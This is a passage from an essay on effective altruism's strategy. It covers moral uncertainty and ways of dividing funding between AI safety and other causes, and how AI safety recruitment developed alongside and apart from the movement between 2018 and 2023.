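This is a weak basis for a movement's strategy. A child protected from malaria benefits equally no matter who paid for the net, and if a thousand donors each back a different long shot, some of the projects will probably succeed even if no donor hedges. The argument is stronger against a movement that works only on AI, because its long shots can all fail together. If advanced AI would have been safe without any safety work, hundreds of safety projects will have prevented nothing.

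Caution can also favour AI safety. Someone who worries mainly about how badly the world could turn out, whatever their own part in it, may want to spend more on preventing extinction, much as a household buys insurance it will probably never use.

### Views without a common scale

The budget model assumes that the value of AI safety and the value of other causes can be measured in the same unit. In January 2018, Open Philanthropy explained why it doubted this. Suppose a funder gives equal credence to two views, one on which a chicken counts for 1 per cent of a human and one on which it counts for nothing. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5 per cent of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. But if the funder measures in chicken lives instead, a human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second.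 The average is then astronomical too, so helping the people always comes out better.

The funder's beliefs are the same in both calculations, and the choice of unit alone reverses the answer. Open Philanthropy saw a similar difficulty in comparing the prevention of extinction, which allows future people to exist, with improving the lives of people who will exist anyway. Method was also a problem, because some people reject speculative estimates about the distant future, and a calculation that relies on such estimates can't fairly test their objection.

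Open Philanthropy therefore planned to divide its money into "buckets", each with its own standard of success. It expected to recommend that at least half of its available money go to improving the long-term future and about 10 per cent to "straightforward charity", meaning help for the less fortunate that didn't depend on exotic claims. For the latter, it would in practice follow GiveWell's recommendations. Its leaders found it hard to explain why the 10 per cent mattered, but agreed that they would worry more about deceiving themselves without it.

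Separate buckets can also let a funder take unusual bargains. In one of Open Philanthropy's hypothetical examples, a funder believes that campaigns for hens do the equivalent of 5 years of human good per dollar, while the usual health charity needs $500 to do one year's worth. Someone then offers a treatment for a rare disease that would do 2 million years of good for $1 million. That is a thousand times better than the usual health grant but less than half as good as the hen campaigns, so a funder who judged all grants by one common measure would turn it down. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment.

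The foundation has since given moral disagreement a larger part in its reasoning. *Worldview Diversification*, the revised explanation it published under its new name, Coefficient Giving, puts the lack of a common moral scale first and diminishing returns second. The foundation describes four worldviews, centred on present human wellbeing, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals, and says it generally divides resources according to how credible each seems. It acknowledges that this will fail to maximise impact by any single standard.

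The change makes the case for hedging harder to rebut, because a very high estimate of the value of AI safety no longer automatically settles the question. It also makes the case depend on a controversial philosophical claim, as Coefficient Giving acknowledges. Someone who thinks moral views can be compared will see the 10 per cent for straightforward charity as a sacrifice. Much of the dispute over AI also concerns facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is and whether research can prevent one, and people who share the same values can put those on a common scale.

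### Letting moral views bargain

If moral views have no common scale, a funder needs some other way to divide the money. Karnofsky suggested imagining people with different values who make an agreement before any of them knows who will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will fund some of everyone's favourite causes. Under his rule for diminishing returns, a rich person who gave nine tenths of their money to the others' causes would still achieve half as much by their own standards, while the others would gain a great deal.

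The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others proposed a moral parliament, in which moral theories send delegates who debate and settle what to do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, worked out a version in which the theories bargain with one another. Their later version uses a standard solution from the mathematician John Nash. It compares each side's position under a deal with its position if talks fail, and multiplies the gains together. To allow for credence, each gain carries a power equal to the probability that its theory is right:

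(gain for the AI view)^p × (gain for the other view)^(1 − p)

The best deal maximizes this product. If all the AI view's values are multiplied by a thousand, every deal's product rises by the same factor, so the best deal doesn't change. Claiming that a theory's concerns are astronomically important therefore doesn't get it more money.

The effect is clearest when the methods are compared, as in the table, which uses the earlier case where AI safety is worth 1,000 if the AI view is right and other causes are worth 1. The result for the bargain assumes constant returns and that nobody gets anything if talks fail.

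| Method | AI share if the AI view has 10% credence | AI share if it has 60% credence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the most credible view | 0% | 100% |
| Maximise expected value, constant returns | 100% | 100% |
| Maximise expected value, logarithmic returns | 99% | 99.8% |
| Nash bargain | 10% | 60% |

Bargaining protects whichever view is in the minority. If credence in the AI view is 60 per cent, other causes get 40 per cent of the money, whereas maximising expected value would leave them almost nothing. If it is 10 per cent, AI safety gets a tenth, whereas following the most credible view would leave it nothing. Bargaining is also less prone to what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a very improbable theory determines a decision because its stakes are so high.

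The drawback is that bargaining also cancels out real differences in importance. If AI safety is a thousand times more valuable, a bargain that gives it 10 per cent loses most of the good the money could do. The result also depends on what happens if bargaining fails and on which decisions are grouped into a single bargain. In the 2019 paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred maximising expected value. In the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they compared bargaining with a form of expected value that uses the theories' structure to put them on a common scale, for example by giving each the same spread of values. They considered it an open question which approach was better.

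Michael Plant, a philosopher who works on wellbeing, developed a simpler proposal. In *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), a person divides their resources among imaginary agents, one for each moral theory, in proportion to their credence in that theory. The agents may then trade. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor torn between a theory that favours global health and one that favours the future. On one plausible proposal, she gives 60 per cent of her donations to global health. Trade helps when the agents want different things from her. If the agent for the future cares most about her career and the agent for health cares most about her money, she could work on AI safety and donate to malaria charities.

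Proportional shares are easy to understand, but the proposal assumes them, and a supporter of expected value would dispute that assumption. The proposal works better as a way for people with different convictions to cooperate than as an argument for one of them to give up money.

Rethink Priorities turned these ideas into a Moral Parliament Tool, which lets users give seats to different worldviews and see how the parliament would spend a budget. The organization's *Metanormative Methods* sets out the voting and bargaining rules behind the tool. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a related model to divide real donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks.

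The fund's model allocates an assumed budget of $200 million, $2 million at a time, lowering each recipient's score as its best opportunities run out. It repeats this under nine methods for combining worldviews, including Nash bargaining, and averages the results, weighting each method by how much the researchers trust it. If a worldview includes some probability of a near-term AI catastrophe, the model also reduces the value of non-AI work by that percentage under that worldview, because such a catastrophe could undo the work.

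A reader asked whether effects more than 500 years away would outweigh everything else. Rethink Priorities replied that giving that period any meaningful weight does produce very large scores for the catastrophic-risk funds. Other causes keep their share because the model uses 14 worldviews, some of which give the far future no weight at all. That share therefore depends partly on which worldviews the researchers chose to include.

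Readers questioned other choices too. One pointed out that the fund's online quiz offered no setting for shrimp between zero and 0.1 per cent of a human's moral weight, although a shrimp has only about a millionth as many neurons as a human. Another objected that half of the research team members he had looked up had been strong advocates for animals, while none seemed especially interested in global health. Rethink Priorities answered that the project's leader had started out in global health research, and asked critics to point to specific inputs they thought were wrong. Critics can at least do that because the inputs are published, which is usually not the case when donors divide money by instinct.

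### Keeping the option to change course

Hedging may be worthwhile even for someone who thinks AI is the best cause today, because their opinion could change. Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to employ staff and support fields in several causes so that it could expand quickly if one of them later looked much stronger. His own view of the risks of advanced AI had changed, as he wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), published three months before he made this argument.

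An example with invented numbers shows when flexibility is worthwhile. A movement of 1,000 people can train its members as either AI specialists or generalists, and generalists are 20 per cent less productive at AI work. There is a 30 per cent chance that AI proves to be the wrong priority. In that case, 60 per cent of generalists would move to a better cause, compared with 15 per cent of specialists. Each person who moves would do one unit of useful work, and the rest would do none.

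The generalists achieve 800 units if AI is the right priority and 600 if it isn't, while the specialists achieve 1,000 and 150 respectively.

| Chance that AI is the wrong priority | Generalists, average result | Specialists, average result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7 × 800 + 0.3 × 600 = 740 | 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 150 = 745 |
| 40% | 0.6 × 800 + 0.4 × 600 = 720 | 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 150 = 660 |

On these numbers, someone should train specialists if they put the chance of error below about 31 per cent, and generalists if they put it higher. The two strategies are almost equal at 30 per cent, and generalists do clearly better at 40.

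The result depends heavily on how much more likely generalists are to move than specialists. If only 30 per cent of the generalists moved, their average at a 30 per cent chance of error would fall from 740 to 650, well below the specialists' 745. The productivity loss also matters. If generalists were 10 per cent less productive instead of 20, their average would rise to 810.

The example also favours generalists by assuming that the new cause is as valuable as AI safety would have been and that the mistake is discovered immediately. If the new cause is worth half as much, the chance of error has to reach about 47 per cent before generalists are the better choice. The threshold is the same if everyone instead discovers the mistake halfway through their careers. If advanced AI is expected soon, a late discovery would be even less useful.

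Hedging across causes can also help a movement find out that it was wrong. Karnofsky thought Open Philanthropy's work on AI was worth doing, but more likely than not to have no impact. A funder that backs only such work could see no success for years, whether it chose well or badly. He argued that working in ten very different causes would be a better test, because if all of them failed, the funder would have some evidence that its judgement was poor. This is a reason to keep some work with quicker results, such as health or animal campaigns, although success against malaria is little evidence about whether AI safety research works.

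### If investment in AI collapses

A crash in AI investment would test several kinds of hedging at once. Share prices would fall, companies would cut research, and progress might slow. Politicians and the public might decide that the warnings about AI had been part of the hype. If the movement's largest donors held AI shares, they would have less to give just as its main cause lost support.

A crash wouldn't prove that AI was safe. Investors can lose money on a technology that later transforms the economy, as many did on internet companies in 2000. Slower progress could make safety work more useful by giving researchers more time, and layoffs could make good engineers cheaper to hire. The period after a crash might therefore be the best time for the movement to expand its work on AI safety, not abandon it.

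The financial danger calls for a different hedge, because funding several causes doesn't protect any of them if they all depend on the same donors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a movement receives $100 million a year from people with AI shares and $20 million from people who give part of their wages. If the shares lose 60 per cent of their value and the shareholders cut their giving in proportion, the total drops from $120 million to $60 million. The loss is the same whether the movement was spending its money on AI, bednets or both.

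A broad movement would be safer only if its breadth attracted different donors. Ordinary earners who pledge to give could be those donors, since many people who would give to a malaria charity have no interest in AI. If an AI-only movement attracted $5 million from wage earners instead of $20 million, the same crash would leave it with $45 million. Large donors could protect the work more directly by selling some of their shares in advance and putting the money in safer assets.

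The risk to the movement's judgement is harder to insure against, because people tend to reconsider their priorities during a panic. Open Philanthropy discussed a type of agreement that could help. Supporters of long-term and near-term causes could agree in advance that the long-term side would get more money if the risk of civilisational collapse over the next century rose above a certain level, and the near-term side would get more if it fell below another. A stock market crash would then move money only if it changed the estimated risk.

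### Whether a broad movement is easier to redirect

The case for option value depends on people in a broad movement being able and willing to switch causes. But a movement can be broad because it has many generalists or because it has separate groups of specialists. If 500 people know only malaria and 500 know only AI, the movement has hedged across causes but will find it hard to shift people between them. The malaria experts can't quickly become machine-learning researchers, and the researchers know little about distributing nets.

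A critic of Wage's case for recruitment warned that even generalists may stay attached to the cause that first interested them. Effective altruism's shift from poverty towards AI shows that a broad movement can change its priorities, but this may have happened mainly because new people joined, while earlier members kept working on poverty. If so, the movement is less flexible than its history suggests.

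Some specialists can also change fields more easily than the invented example assumes. Someone who can draft AI regulation could use much the same skills on pandemic policy, while an expert in the inner workings of language models would find a move harder. The example's 15 per cent may therefore be too low for policy staff and about right for some researchers.

Even a large funder with several causes redirects money slowly, though money should be easier to redirect than people. Open Philanthropy preferred stable budgets because its specialists needed to plan and because good grants depended on relationships built over years. When it decided that a cause should get less money, it might reduce the budget over several years. It also expected to stay in an existing cause when a new one looked only slightly better, since switching was hard on its staff and grantees.

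A funder can nevertheless keep an option open with a small staff. Karnofsky found that most of the benefit of entering a cause came from one full-time employee, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give informed feedback. A foundation that puts most of its money into AI safety could keep teams of that size in global health and animal welfare and expand them if its views changed. This wouldn't require many generalists, but the foundation would need people to hire when it expanded the teams, and a broad movement is supposed to supply them.

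## Recruiting for AI safety with and without effective altruism, 2018–2023

AI safety can recruit from a broad EA movement, but it may not need one. Someone could read about the dangers of AI, train for the work and take a job in it without ever weighing global health against animal welfare. Few people seem to have taken this route in the 2010s. By 2023, AI safety groups at several universities were attracting students who never came to EA events, and some of the movement's leaders doubted that EA was still the best starting point for people entering the field.

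### How people got into the field before 2020

The most detailed evidence comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran in autumn 2020. It invited 242 people, and 217 answered, typically taking two or three hours. Most worked, or hoped to work, on problems that the foundation's longtermist staff considered priorities, chiefly AI risk, biosecurity and building the EA community. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, asked respondents what had most increased the good they expected to do, and listed 34 possible influences connected with EA or close to it.

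Respondents gave organisations such as 80,000 Hours and CEA 60 to 70 per cent of the credit. Books, articles and other writing got 20 to 30 per cent, and local groups and discussion platforms got 10 to 20 per cent. Open Philanthropy reported that on a separate question, which also let people credit individuals, about 30 per cent of the credit went to conversations and other personal interactions.

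Local groups did better when respondents had to name their few most important influences without a list. Respondents named EA groups far more often than any of the other listed influences, and 155 of the 217 had had some contact with one. According to Open Philanthropy, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44 per cent of all the credit that went to groups, or 53 per cent when the foundation gave more weight to the people whose careers it thought most valuable.

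These answers show which parts of EA helped people who passed through it, but not how many people reached AI safety by another route, because the foundation chose its sample partly by closeness to EA. It asked well-connected advisers to recommend people, and some of them worked at organisations on the list. Invitees also had to know EA or related ideas well, or have close enough ties to the community that such personal questions wouldn't seem strange.

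Suppose, for example, that 400 people do valuable work on AI risk and half of them came through EA. If the advisers know 80 per cent of that half but only 20 per cent of the other half, they will recommend 160 people from EA and 40 others. EA will then seem to have produced four fifths of the field instead of half.

The sample also left out almost everyone EA had put off, since they would not have had the kind of career that led to an invitation. Rose thought most of the influences people described dated from 2015 to 2018, so the survey mostly covers recruitment well before ChatGPT. Rethink Priorities' open survey of the movement that year, *EA Survey 2020*, had about ten times as many respondents, and just over half said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved. But its respondents were all already involved in EA, so it is no better as a source on people who came another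 way.

Recruiters' impressions suggest that people can come to AI safety through EA but work on it for other reasons. Zabel had noticed that many people reached this work through EA, though many others came from the rationalist community, an overlapping network of people interested in clear reasoning and AI. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had organised groups at Stanford and in Boston, believed that a large portion of those working full-time on AI risk, perhaps most, were not motivated mainly by impartial concern for future people. Both could be right, since an EA group may introduce a student to the problem and the student may then work on it out of concern for their own survival.

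### Pitching extinction directly

In early 2022, two writers who accepted EA's concern about AI urged its recruiters to stop leading with moral philosophy. Introductory courses often asked newcomers whether people in the distant future matter as much as people alive today. Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), considered this a distraction. In his view, anyone who sees at least a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in their lifetime, and at least a 0.1 per cent chance of one from biological threats, already has enough reason to prioritise these problems. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is alarming even without counting future generations.

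Nanda, who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, illustrated his own argument. He worked on AI safety even though he doubted total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, and cared more about people alive today than about distant generations.

Two months later, the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"* (2022). He cited a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, that gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. If that was right, people under about 50 could reasonably fear that AI would kill them and everyone they knew. Alexander thought it odd to begin instead with the moral claims of people born in the year 30,000.

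He also argued that counting future generations rarely changes what a donor should do. If only people alive today count, cutting the chance of an apocalypse by one in a million saves about 7,000 lives on average. Saving that many through the charities GiveWell recommends would cost about $30 million. A donor who ignores future generations should therefore still prefer AI safety if $30 million spent on it lowers the risk by more than one in a million. Alexander expected it to lower the risk by much more, but he was guessing about tractability, where the evidence for AI safety is weakest.

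MacAskill, who was about to publish a book on longtermism, replied under Alexander's post. He doubted that warnings about extinction would persuade more people than appeals to concern for future generations. In tests by Rethink Priorities, the educated public had responded about equally well to both messages. When people were asked how much governments should prepare for each of about ten dangers, AI came last. MacAskill argued that a campaign about extinction would soon become one about AI, since most specialists thought AI was the largest existential risk. His worry was reasonable in 2022, but ChatGPT appeared a few months later and the test results quickly became outdated.

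MacAskill's other objection has held up better. He wanted to promote goals instead of means, because people who adopt a means for their own reasons may do something unexpected with it. Someone who gives up beef for their health may eat more chicken, which doesn't help animals. Similarly, a recruit who hears that AI could transform their own life may decide that the possible benefits, such as living far longer, outweigh a small risk, and want companies to build it faster. If progress slows, people who joined out of fear may leave, whereas someone who cares about the long-term future would look for the next most useful problem. MacAskill also thought humanity could survive and still lose much of what made the future valuable if AI permanently locked in bad values, and a pitch about staying alive wouldn't attract people to work on that problem.

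### FTX, ChatGPT and the EA name

In 2022 EA could afford to recruit on a larger scale than ever before. *Vox* reported that August that the movement had about $26.6 billion in backing. In 2015 the organisers of its main conference had been too short of cash to pay for the same reporter's flight. Sam Bankman-Fried, then worth $12.8 billion, said he would give almost all his fortune to causes aligned with EA. His foundation offered to bring 10 to 25 effective altruists to the Bahamas, with travel, housing for up to six months and $10,000 each.

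While Bankman-Fried's Future Fund was running, some of the new money was available specifically to people interested in AI safety, who could use it to spend a summer in the San Francisco Bay Area or to change careers. A commenter on *Should the EA community be cause-first or member-first?* knew of no equivalent for other causes. The boom therefore enlarged EA and also made a career in AI safety much easier to try.

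FTX collapsed in November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month. The following March, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy asked senior people from the foundation, CEA, 80,000 Hours and MacAskill's institute at Oxford whether the movement should recruit differently. According to *Update on cause area focus working group* (2023), the working group's eight members rated the harm to EA's reputation at 4.5 on average, on a scale where 5 meant moderate damage and 10 meant catastrophe.

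They were hardly neutral judges, but Jeyapragasan had also expected worse. Most students he met at top universities treated the collapse as a story about cryptocurrency. FTX wasn't the only embarrassment. Open Philanthropy drew attention when it admitted in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that a building that could be parodied as an "effective altruist castle" had hurt people who had nothing to do with it.

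Meanwhile, AI risk was becoming much easier to raise with strangers. GPT-4 and two widely signed public letters on the dangers of AI followed ChatGPT in 2023. Recruiters could now refer to tools their listeners already used.

Seven of the eight leaders wanted to move some outreach from EA to particular causes, though none wanted to move all of it. They agreed that CEA should keep running EA conferences but replace one of its three annual conferences with one on existential risk or AI, mainly to see what would happen. Nobody wanted to drop the term "effective altruism". An organiser from EA's New York group objected that the meetings had included nobody who regularly dealt with newcomers. The objection is fair, because the leaders were judging how newcomers would react.

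Open Philanthropy had already begun to shift its funding, and its longtermist team expected to spend a smaller share on EA groups and a larger share on building particular fields. According to the organization's *Effective Altruism Community Growth* page, the team replaced its old name, which had included both "effective altruism" and "longtermism", with Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building.

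### Zabel's case for recruiting without EA

The fullest argument for this change was written before both FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release. In *EA and Longtermism*, Zabel (2023) published a memo she had written in July 2022, while leading the Open Philanthropy team that funded EA's growth. She argued that EA and longtermism were no longer "cruxes" for working on existential risk, meaning beliefs on which the decision to do so depends.

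Zabel thought the old approach had been reasonable when dangerous AI seemed remote, because caring about the distant future was then one of the few reasons to work on it. But AI had since advanced a lot, and more credible people were making the case for concern. Covid had also shown that respected institutions could handle a disaster badly. She thought these changes made it harder to justify recruiting people to AI safety indirectly, through EA.

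Zabel was mainly worried about losing people who found EA's way of thinking cold. EA requires them to reason about good deeds in numbers and to be open to problems that don't move them. Longtermism also requires them to think about beings who may live very far away in space and time. She thought someone could agree with every step and still go and do something more exciting. With the direct version, they only need to accept that a small group of people may be doing something reckless with technology and that it would be good to stop them.

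People with no interest in EA do much of the valuable work in global health and farm animal welfare, and Zabel saw no reason why AI should be different. She also passed on a claim by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, that people who share a community with those working on other causes find it awkward to say bluntly that their own cause matters far more. She warned that readers would tend to overrate EA as a starting point because they and most of their friends had started there.

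The best evidence against her, as she acknowledged, was that relatively few of the people she knew working full-time on AI or biological risks had come in through the direct pitch alone, although this was less true by 2023. But recruiters had hardly tried that pitch, so the small number of people it had brought in is weak evidence of how well it works. A related approach had already had some success. Jeyapragasan had helped run the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which had no EA in its name, and one summer it took about 70 people into an online research programme. In *Community building in effective altruism (panel discussion)*, held in late 2023, he credited an internship there with starting much of the work on compute governance, which tries to make AI safer by controlling access to computing power. EA organisers ran the initiative, though, so it shows more clearly that recruits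 can do without the label than that the field can do without EA.

Zabel asked only for a medium-sized shift of effort for a few years and wanted to keep the route through EA strong, but several people still objected. Ollie Base, who worked at CEA, suggested that if effective altruists in the early 2010s had applied the same logic to their favourite idea at the time, they might have stopped teaching people to compare causes and just told them that good charities save many lives and that a well-paid job lets you fund them. The movement could then have taken much longer to notice AI. Jelle Donders added that people who want to do the most good will work on existential risk for as long as it is the top priority, but those who joined for existential risk alone have no particular reason to leave when it no longer is.

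Another commenter, Nick Laing, thought that lasting movements need a deep philosophy and that people frightened by a slogan would lose interest. He still suggested testing the idea, which organisers were already doing by then.

Base's example is a good reason for someone to keep comparing causes, but it doesn't show that every AI safety researcher must learn to, because a movement needs far fewer people to choose a problem than to solve it. The objection is stronger when the choice comes up within AI work itself. Zabel gave the case of digital minds, AI systems that might have experiences of their own. If their welfare came to matter more than preventing human extinction, and the two aims conflicted, colleagues who had joined only to prevent extinction would be less helpful. She thought this was worth watching for, but not enough to outweigh the benefits of recruiting them.

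### What the MIT applications can show

Jeyapragasan moved to Boston because he thought he could do more good there than at Stanford, where others could take over his groups. In 2023 he reported that MIT had five times as many applications for AI safety as for EA, which was the clearest evidence for recruiting without EA. He believed the pattern was roughly the same at Harvard, Stanford, Cambridge and probably other universities, with somewhat smaller gaps. Graduate students and professors also took much more interest in AI safety groups than in EA ones.

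An organiser at Carnegie Mellon had also noticed strong interest, and very little overlap between the people who attended EA events and those who attended AI safety events. The small overlap makes the MIT figure more impressive, because it suggests that AI safety groups were finding new people instead of dividing EA's existing audience.

An AI safety programme with five times as many applicants as an EA programme produces more useful researchers if its chance of turning each applicant into one is more than a fifth of the EA programme's. Nobody knew either chance, though the margin seems comfortable. Applicants who would have become researchers anyway don't count, and a student who has won an international olympiad and is already curious about AI may find the field unaided, especially in the year after ChatGPT. Jeyapragasan raised this possibility himself, and thought public attention might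 make outreach on AI much less useful than it had been six months before.

Some recruits might do harm by going into AI "capabilities" work, which makes systems more powerful instead of safer and requires many of the same skills as safety work. One commenter knew people who had gone through AI safety programmes and then taken capabilities jobs because they couldn't or wouldn't find safety ones. Another had heard participants in SERI MATS, a research training programme, joke about having to do the same. Asked for an estimate, Jeyapragasan guessed that university groups produced about one typical capabilities researcher for every 20 typical safety researchers, though he said he didn't really trust his numbers. A reader who knew such people thought even one in ten would be surprisingly low.

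Jeyapragasan thought recruitment might be worthwhile even at a much worse ratio, with more than ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. He reasoned that safety researchers were scarce, while so many people were already rushing into AI that one more made little difference. His case depends more on this judgement than on his estimate of one in 20, and the judgement would be wrong if the extra capabilities researchers were unusually good.

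It is also unclear whether recruiting through EA avoids the problem. A critic commenting on the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* blamed 80,000 Hours more than any other organisation for the many people influenced by EA who worked on AI capabilities. MacAskill had predicted that recruits without EA's goals would be the ones to defect, but nobody had compared them with recruits who shared those goals.

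CEA's groups team published a reply to people who wondered whether AI's prominence had made EA groups obsolete. The reply accepted the case for recruiting on AI directly, but noted that 42 per cent of respondents to the 2020 survey had mentioned local groups. Like McCurdy, it expected EA groups and AI groups to attract different people. It warned that if every excellent organiser moved to AI, EA groups might become irrelevant or disappear, and the movement would then lack them if the risks took an unexpected form.

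The collapse of FTX had made effective altruists ask whether they trusted one another too readily. In its reply, the groups team saw this as one reason to recruit from outside EA. It thought that work on AI might go better if effective altruists were a large minority of the people doing it, since a majority who share an identity find it easy to ignore outsiders.

By the end of 2023, Jeyapragasan had moved some way towards this view. At the panel discussion with Jessica McCurdy, he said he had been surprised by how many of the most involved members of his AI safety group either came from EA or took it up afterwards. He thought EA was unusually good at getting people to act on their beliefs. This qualifies his earlier result, because even if an AI safety group attracts five times as many applicants, many of those who stay may come from EA or be influenced by it. The pattern may also reflect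 who ran the group, since students who spend a year with organisers from EA are likely to hear about it.

He had also begun to think that public concern might make EA more useful. If governments were going to worry about extinction anyway, effective altruists could look at problems that few others would take seriously, such as the welfare of digital minds.

### Two fields growing apart

Barnes turned the same idea into a plan for the whole movement. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (2023), he used two diagrams to contrast how the two fields related up to about 2022 with how they related after AI safety's growth. He hoped AI safety would grow among machine-learning researchers, and EA would grow in other causes and as a movement about its own principles, instead of each expanding into the other. Eventually EA would relate to AI safety as it already did to global health,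 a field that existed before EA and mostly operates without it. Barnes called this rough speculation, and a reader asked what the diagrams were based on besides intuition.

MacAskill was more worried about what would happen if EA and AI safety stayed together. In a 2023 comment that Barnes's readers passed around, he said he feared that AI safety would absorb EA. He had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. His biggest doubt about his own views was that he might think very differently if he had been among different people.

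If an EA group recruits people who already worry about AI, newcomers will meet more such people and find it easier to agree with them. A researcher who commented on *Should the EA community be cause-first or member-first?* admitted moving from nuclear risk to AI partly because they kept having to defend not working on AI in conversations with other effective altruists. A separate AI safety movement would give people who prioritise AI somewhere else to go, and would make EA more likely to notice if they were wrong.

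Members who worked on global health and felt out of place among AI researchers could easily leave, because most health aid was spent outside EA. One of Barnes's commenters estimated that EA had spent $400 million on global health in 2021, about 0.6 per cent of the nearly $70 billion the world spent on health aid. Another commenter asked whether a conference in Boston would be worthwhile for someone in global health. The organisers expected about 10 per cent of attendees to focus on it, which persuaded the commenter to apply.

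AI safety specialists disagreed about how close their field should be to EA. Before a meeting of EA leaders in 2023, Michel Justen, Ollie Base and Angelina Li of CEA sent questions to 54 specialists, and 19 replied. Most respondents thought EA organisations hoping to contribute to AI safety should drop the EA brand. Most also thought contact with EA improved people's work on AI by teaching them to reason carefully and choose sensible priorities, though a few said it could steer promising researchers towards abstract or unproductive questions. Told to assume that AI safety was getting 30 per cent of EA's people and money, respondents proposed shares ranging from about 20 to 100 per cent.

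These experts were known to experienced CEA staff, and only about a third answered, so the sample probably leaned towards EA. This makes it more notable that most wanted the brand gone than that most thought EA did people good.

In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes (2023) noticed that EA organisations had begun to justify their work by catastrophic risk instead of longtermism. They were starting to describe themselves with the direct pitch that Nanda and Alexander wanted for newcomers. Barnes disliked this form of separation. He thought it might attract more resources while harming both the movement's standards of reasoning and work to improve the long-term future that isn't about catastrophes.

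### What recruits think they are joining

Zabel had a moral as well as a practical reason for changing the pitch. She felt uneasy about introducing people to EA in general while being fairly confident that they would reach one particular conclusion. A student might join a group to find out how to help others and learn only later that its organisers already had an answer in mind.

The leaders who met in 2023 largely shared her concern. In the working group's survey, six of the eight agreed that a significant fraction of EA outreach problematically understated how much concern about existential risk motivated it. Five wanted 80,000 Hours to be more explicit about its focus. Nanda also acknowledged that most of the people writing pitches, designing courses and giving career advice were longtermists, and that they shaped this material to recruit more people to their own priorities. Because these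 admissions come from the people responsible, they are stronger evidence than complaints from disappointed recruits.

A commenter on *Should the EA community be cause-first or member-first?* estimated that Open Philanthropy's longtermist team supplied 90 per cent of the foundation's funding for building the EA movement. The post contrasts cause-first communities, which try to get capable people into the most important work whether or not they accept EA's principles, with member-first communities, which help people apply those principles in their own lives, whatever they end up working on. EA Israel leaned towards the member-first approach and, according to the post, was slow to develop a network of people in AI safety and remained weak on animal welfare.

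A community runs into trouble when it advertises one of these and delivers the other. An organiser from EA Israel used to see this every week. People came for help with the good they already wanted to do, and it could take them months or years to realise that the movement mostly wanted them to do something else. Some left disappointed by conferences that were mainly about AI and biosecurity. On this view, honest labelling would also improve recruitment, because the movement had spent its effort on people who wanted something different and missed others who would have come for AI safety if it had advertised that.

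A focus on causes other than AI could also disappoint newcomers. Another organiser had often seen them lose interest because a group talked about effective charities and animals when they cared about mental health, climate change or the danger of war. Any movement that ranks causes will disappoint people who arrive with a favourite. The honesty objection applies only when organisers present the ranking as open although they have largely settled it.

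Mollie Gleiberman, a critic from outside the movement, makes a more serious accusation in her history, *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of 'Doing Good'* (2023). She argues that the movement's leading figures were already intent on promoting AI safety and other existential risk work when it formally began in 2012. This contradicts the familiar account that effective altruists started with poverty and reasoned their way to AI. If she is right, the movement's public emphasis on poverty misrepresented its leaders' main priorities.

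The early history doesn't fit that account neatly. Toby Ord told Vox that he began with an essay question about whether to give up luxuries to save lives, then came across a comparison of health projects in which the best did about 10,000 times as much good for the money as the worst. His interest in poverty was plainly real. Leaders could care about both poverty and AI, so an early interest in AI doesn't prove that they hid it. But the insiders' admissions support a milder version of the charge for the later period, when many organisers expected recruits to move towards existential risk and didn't always tell them.

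MacAskill's promotion of longtermism shows how hard the line can be to draw. In his reply to Alexander, he said he preferred to defend the claim that future generations should be *a* key priority, not *the* key priority. He was more confident of the weaker claim, and in practice it usually led to the same actions. Defending the view one believes most firmly is not dishonest, but a reader who accepts the weaker claim may not realise that MacAskill expects it to lead to much the same actions as the stronger one.

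CEA's groups team advised organisers to tell newcomers early that AI safety is many members' best guess at the top priority, that this guess may be wrong, and that AI safety doesn't suit everyone. It also advised them to be serious about working out what matters most, though that is harder to check. MacAskill later warned, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, that talk of putting principles first could become a cover for sticking with existing causes.

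Recruiting for AI safety by name avoids the original problem, since people don't join such a group expecting to hear about malaria. It can create another if the organisers' own reasons differ from the ones they give. A longtermist who tells students that AI might kill them is giving a reason that may be true but isn't their own motive. Alexander thought that philosophers whose real motive was longtermism should say so. Students who joined to protect their families would want to know this from the start, because their organiser might later decide that the welfare of digital minds matters more.

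## The Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours choose differently, 2024–2025

In March 2025, two of the movement's main recruiters announced different strategies eight days apart. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) would try to grow the whole movement, while 80,000 Hours would focus its new work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Both already gave AI more attention than any other cause, and both said they were following EA's principles. They disagreed about whether newcomers should learn those principles first or go straight to AI, which seemed to be the priority under those principles.

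### A method before an answer

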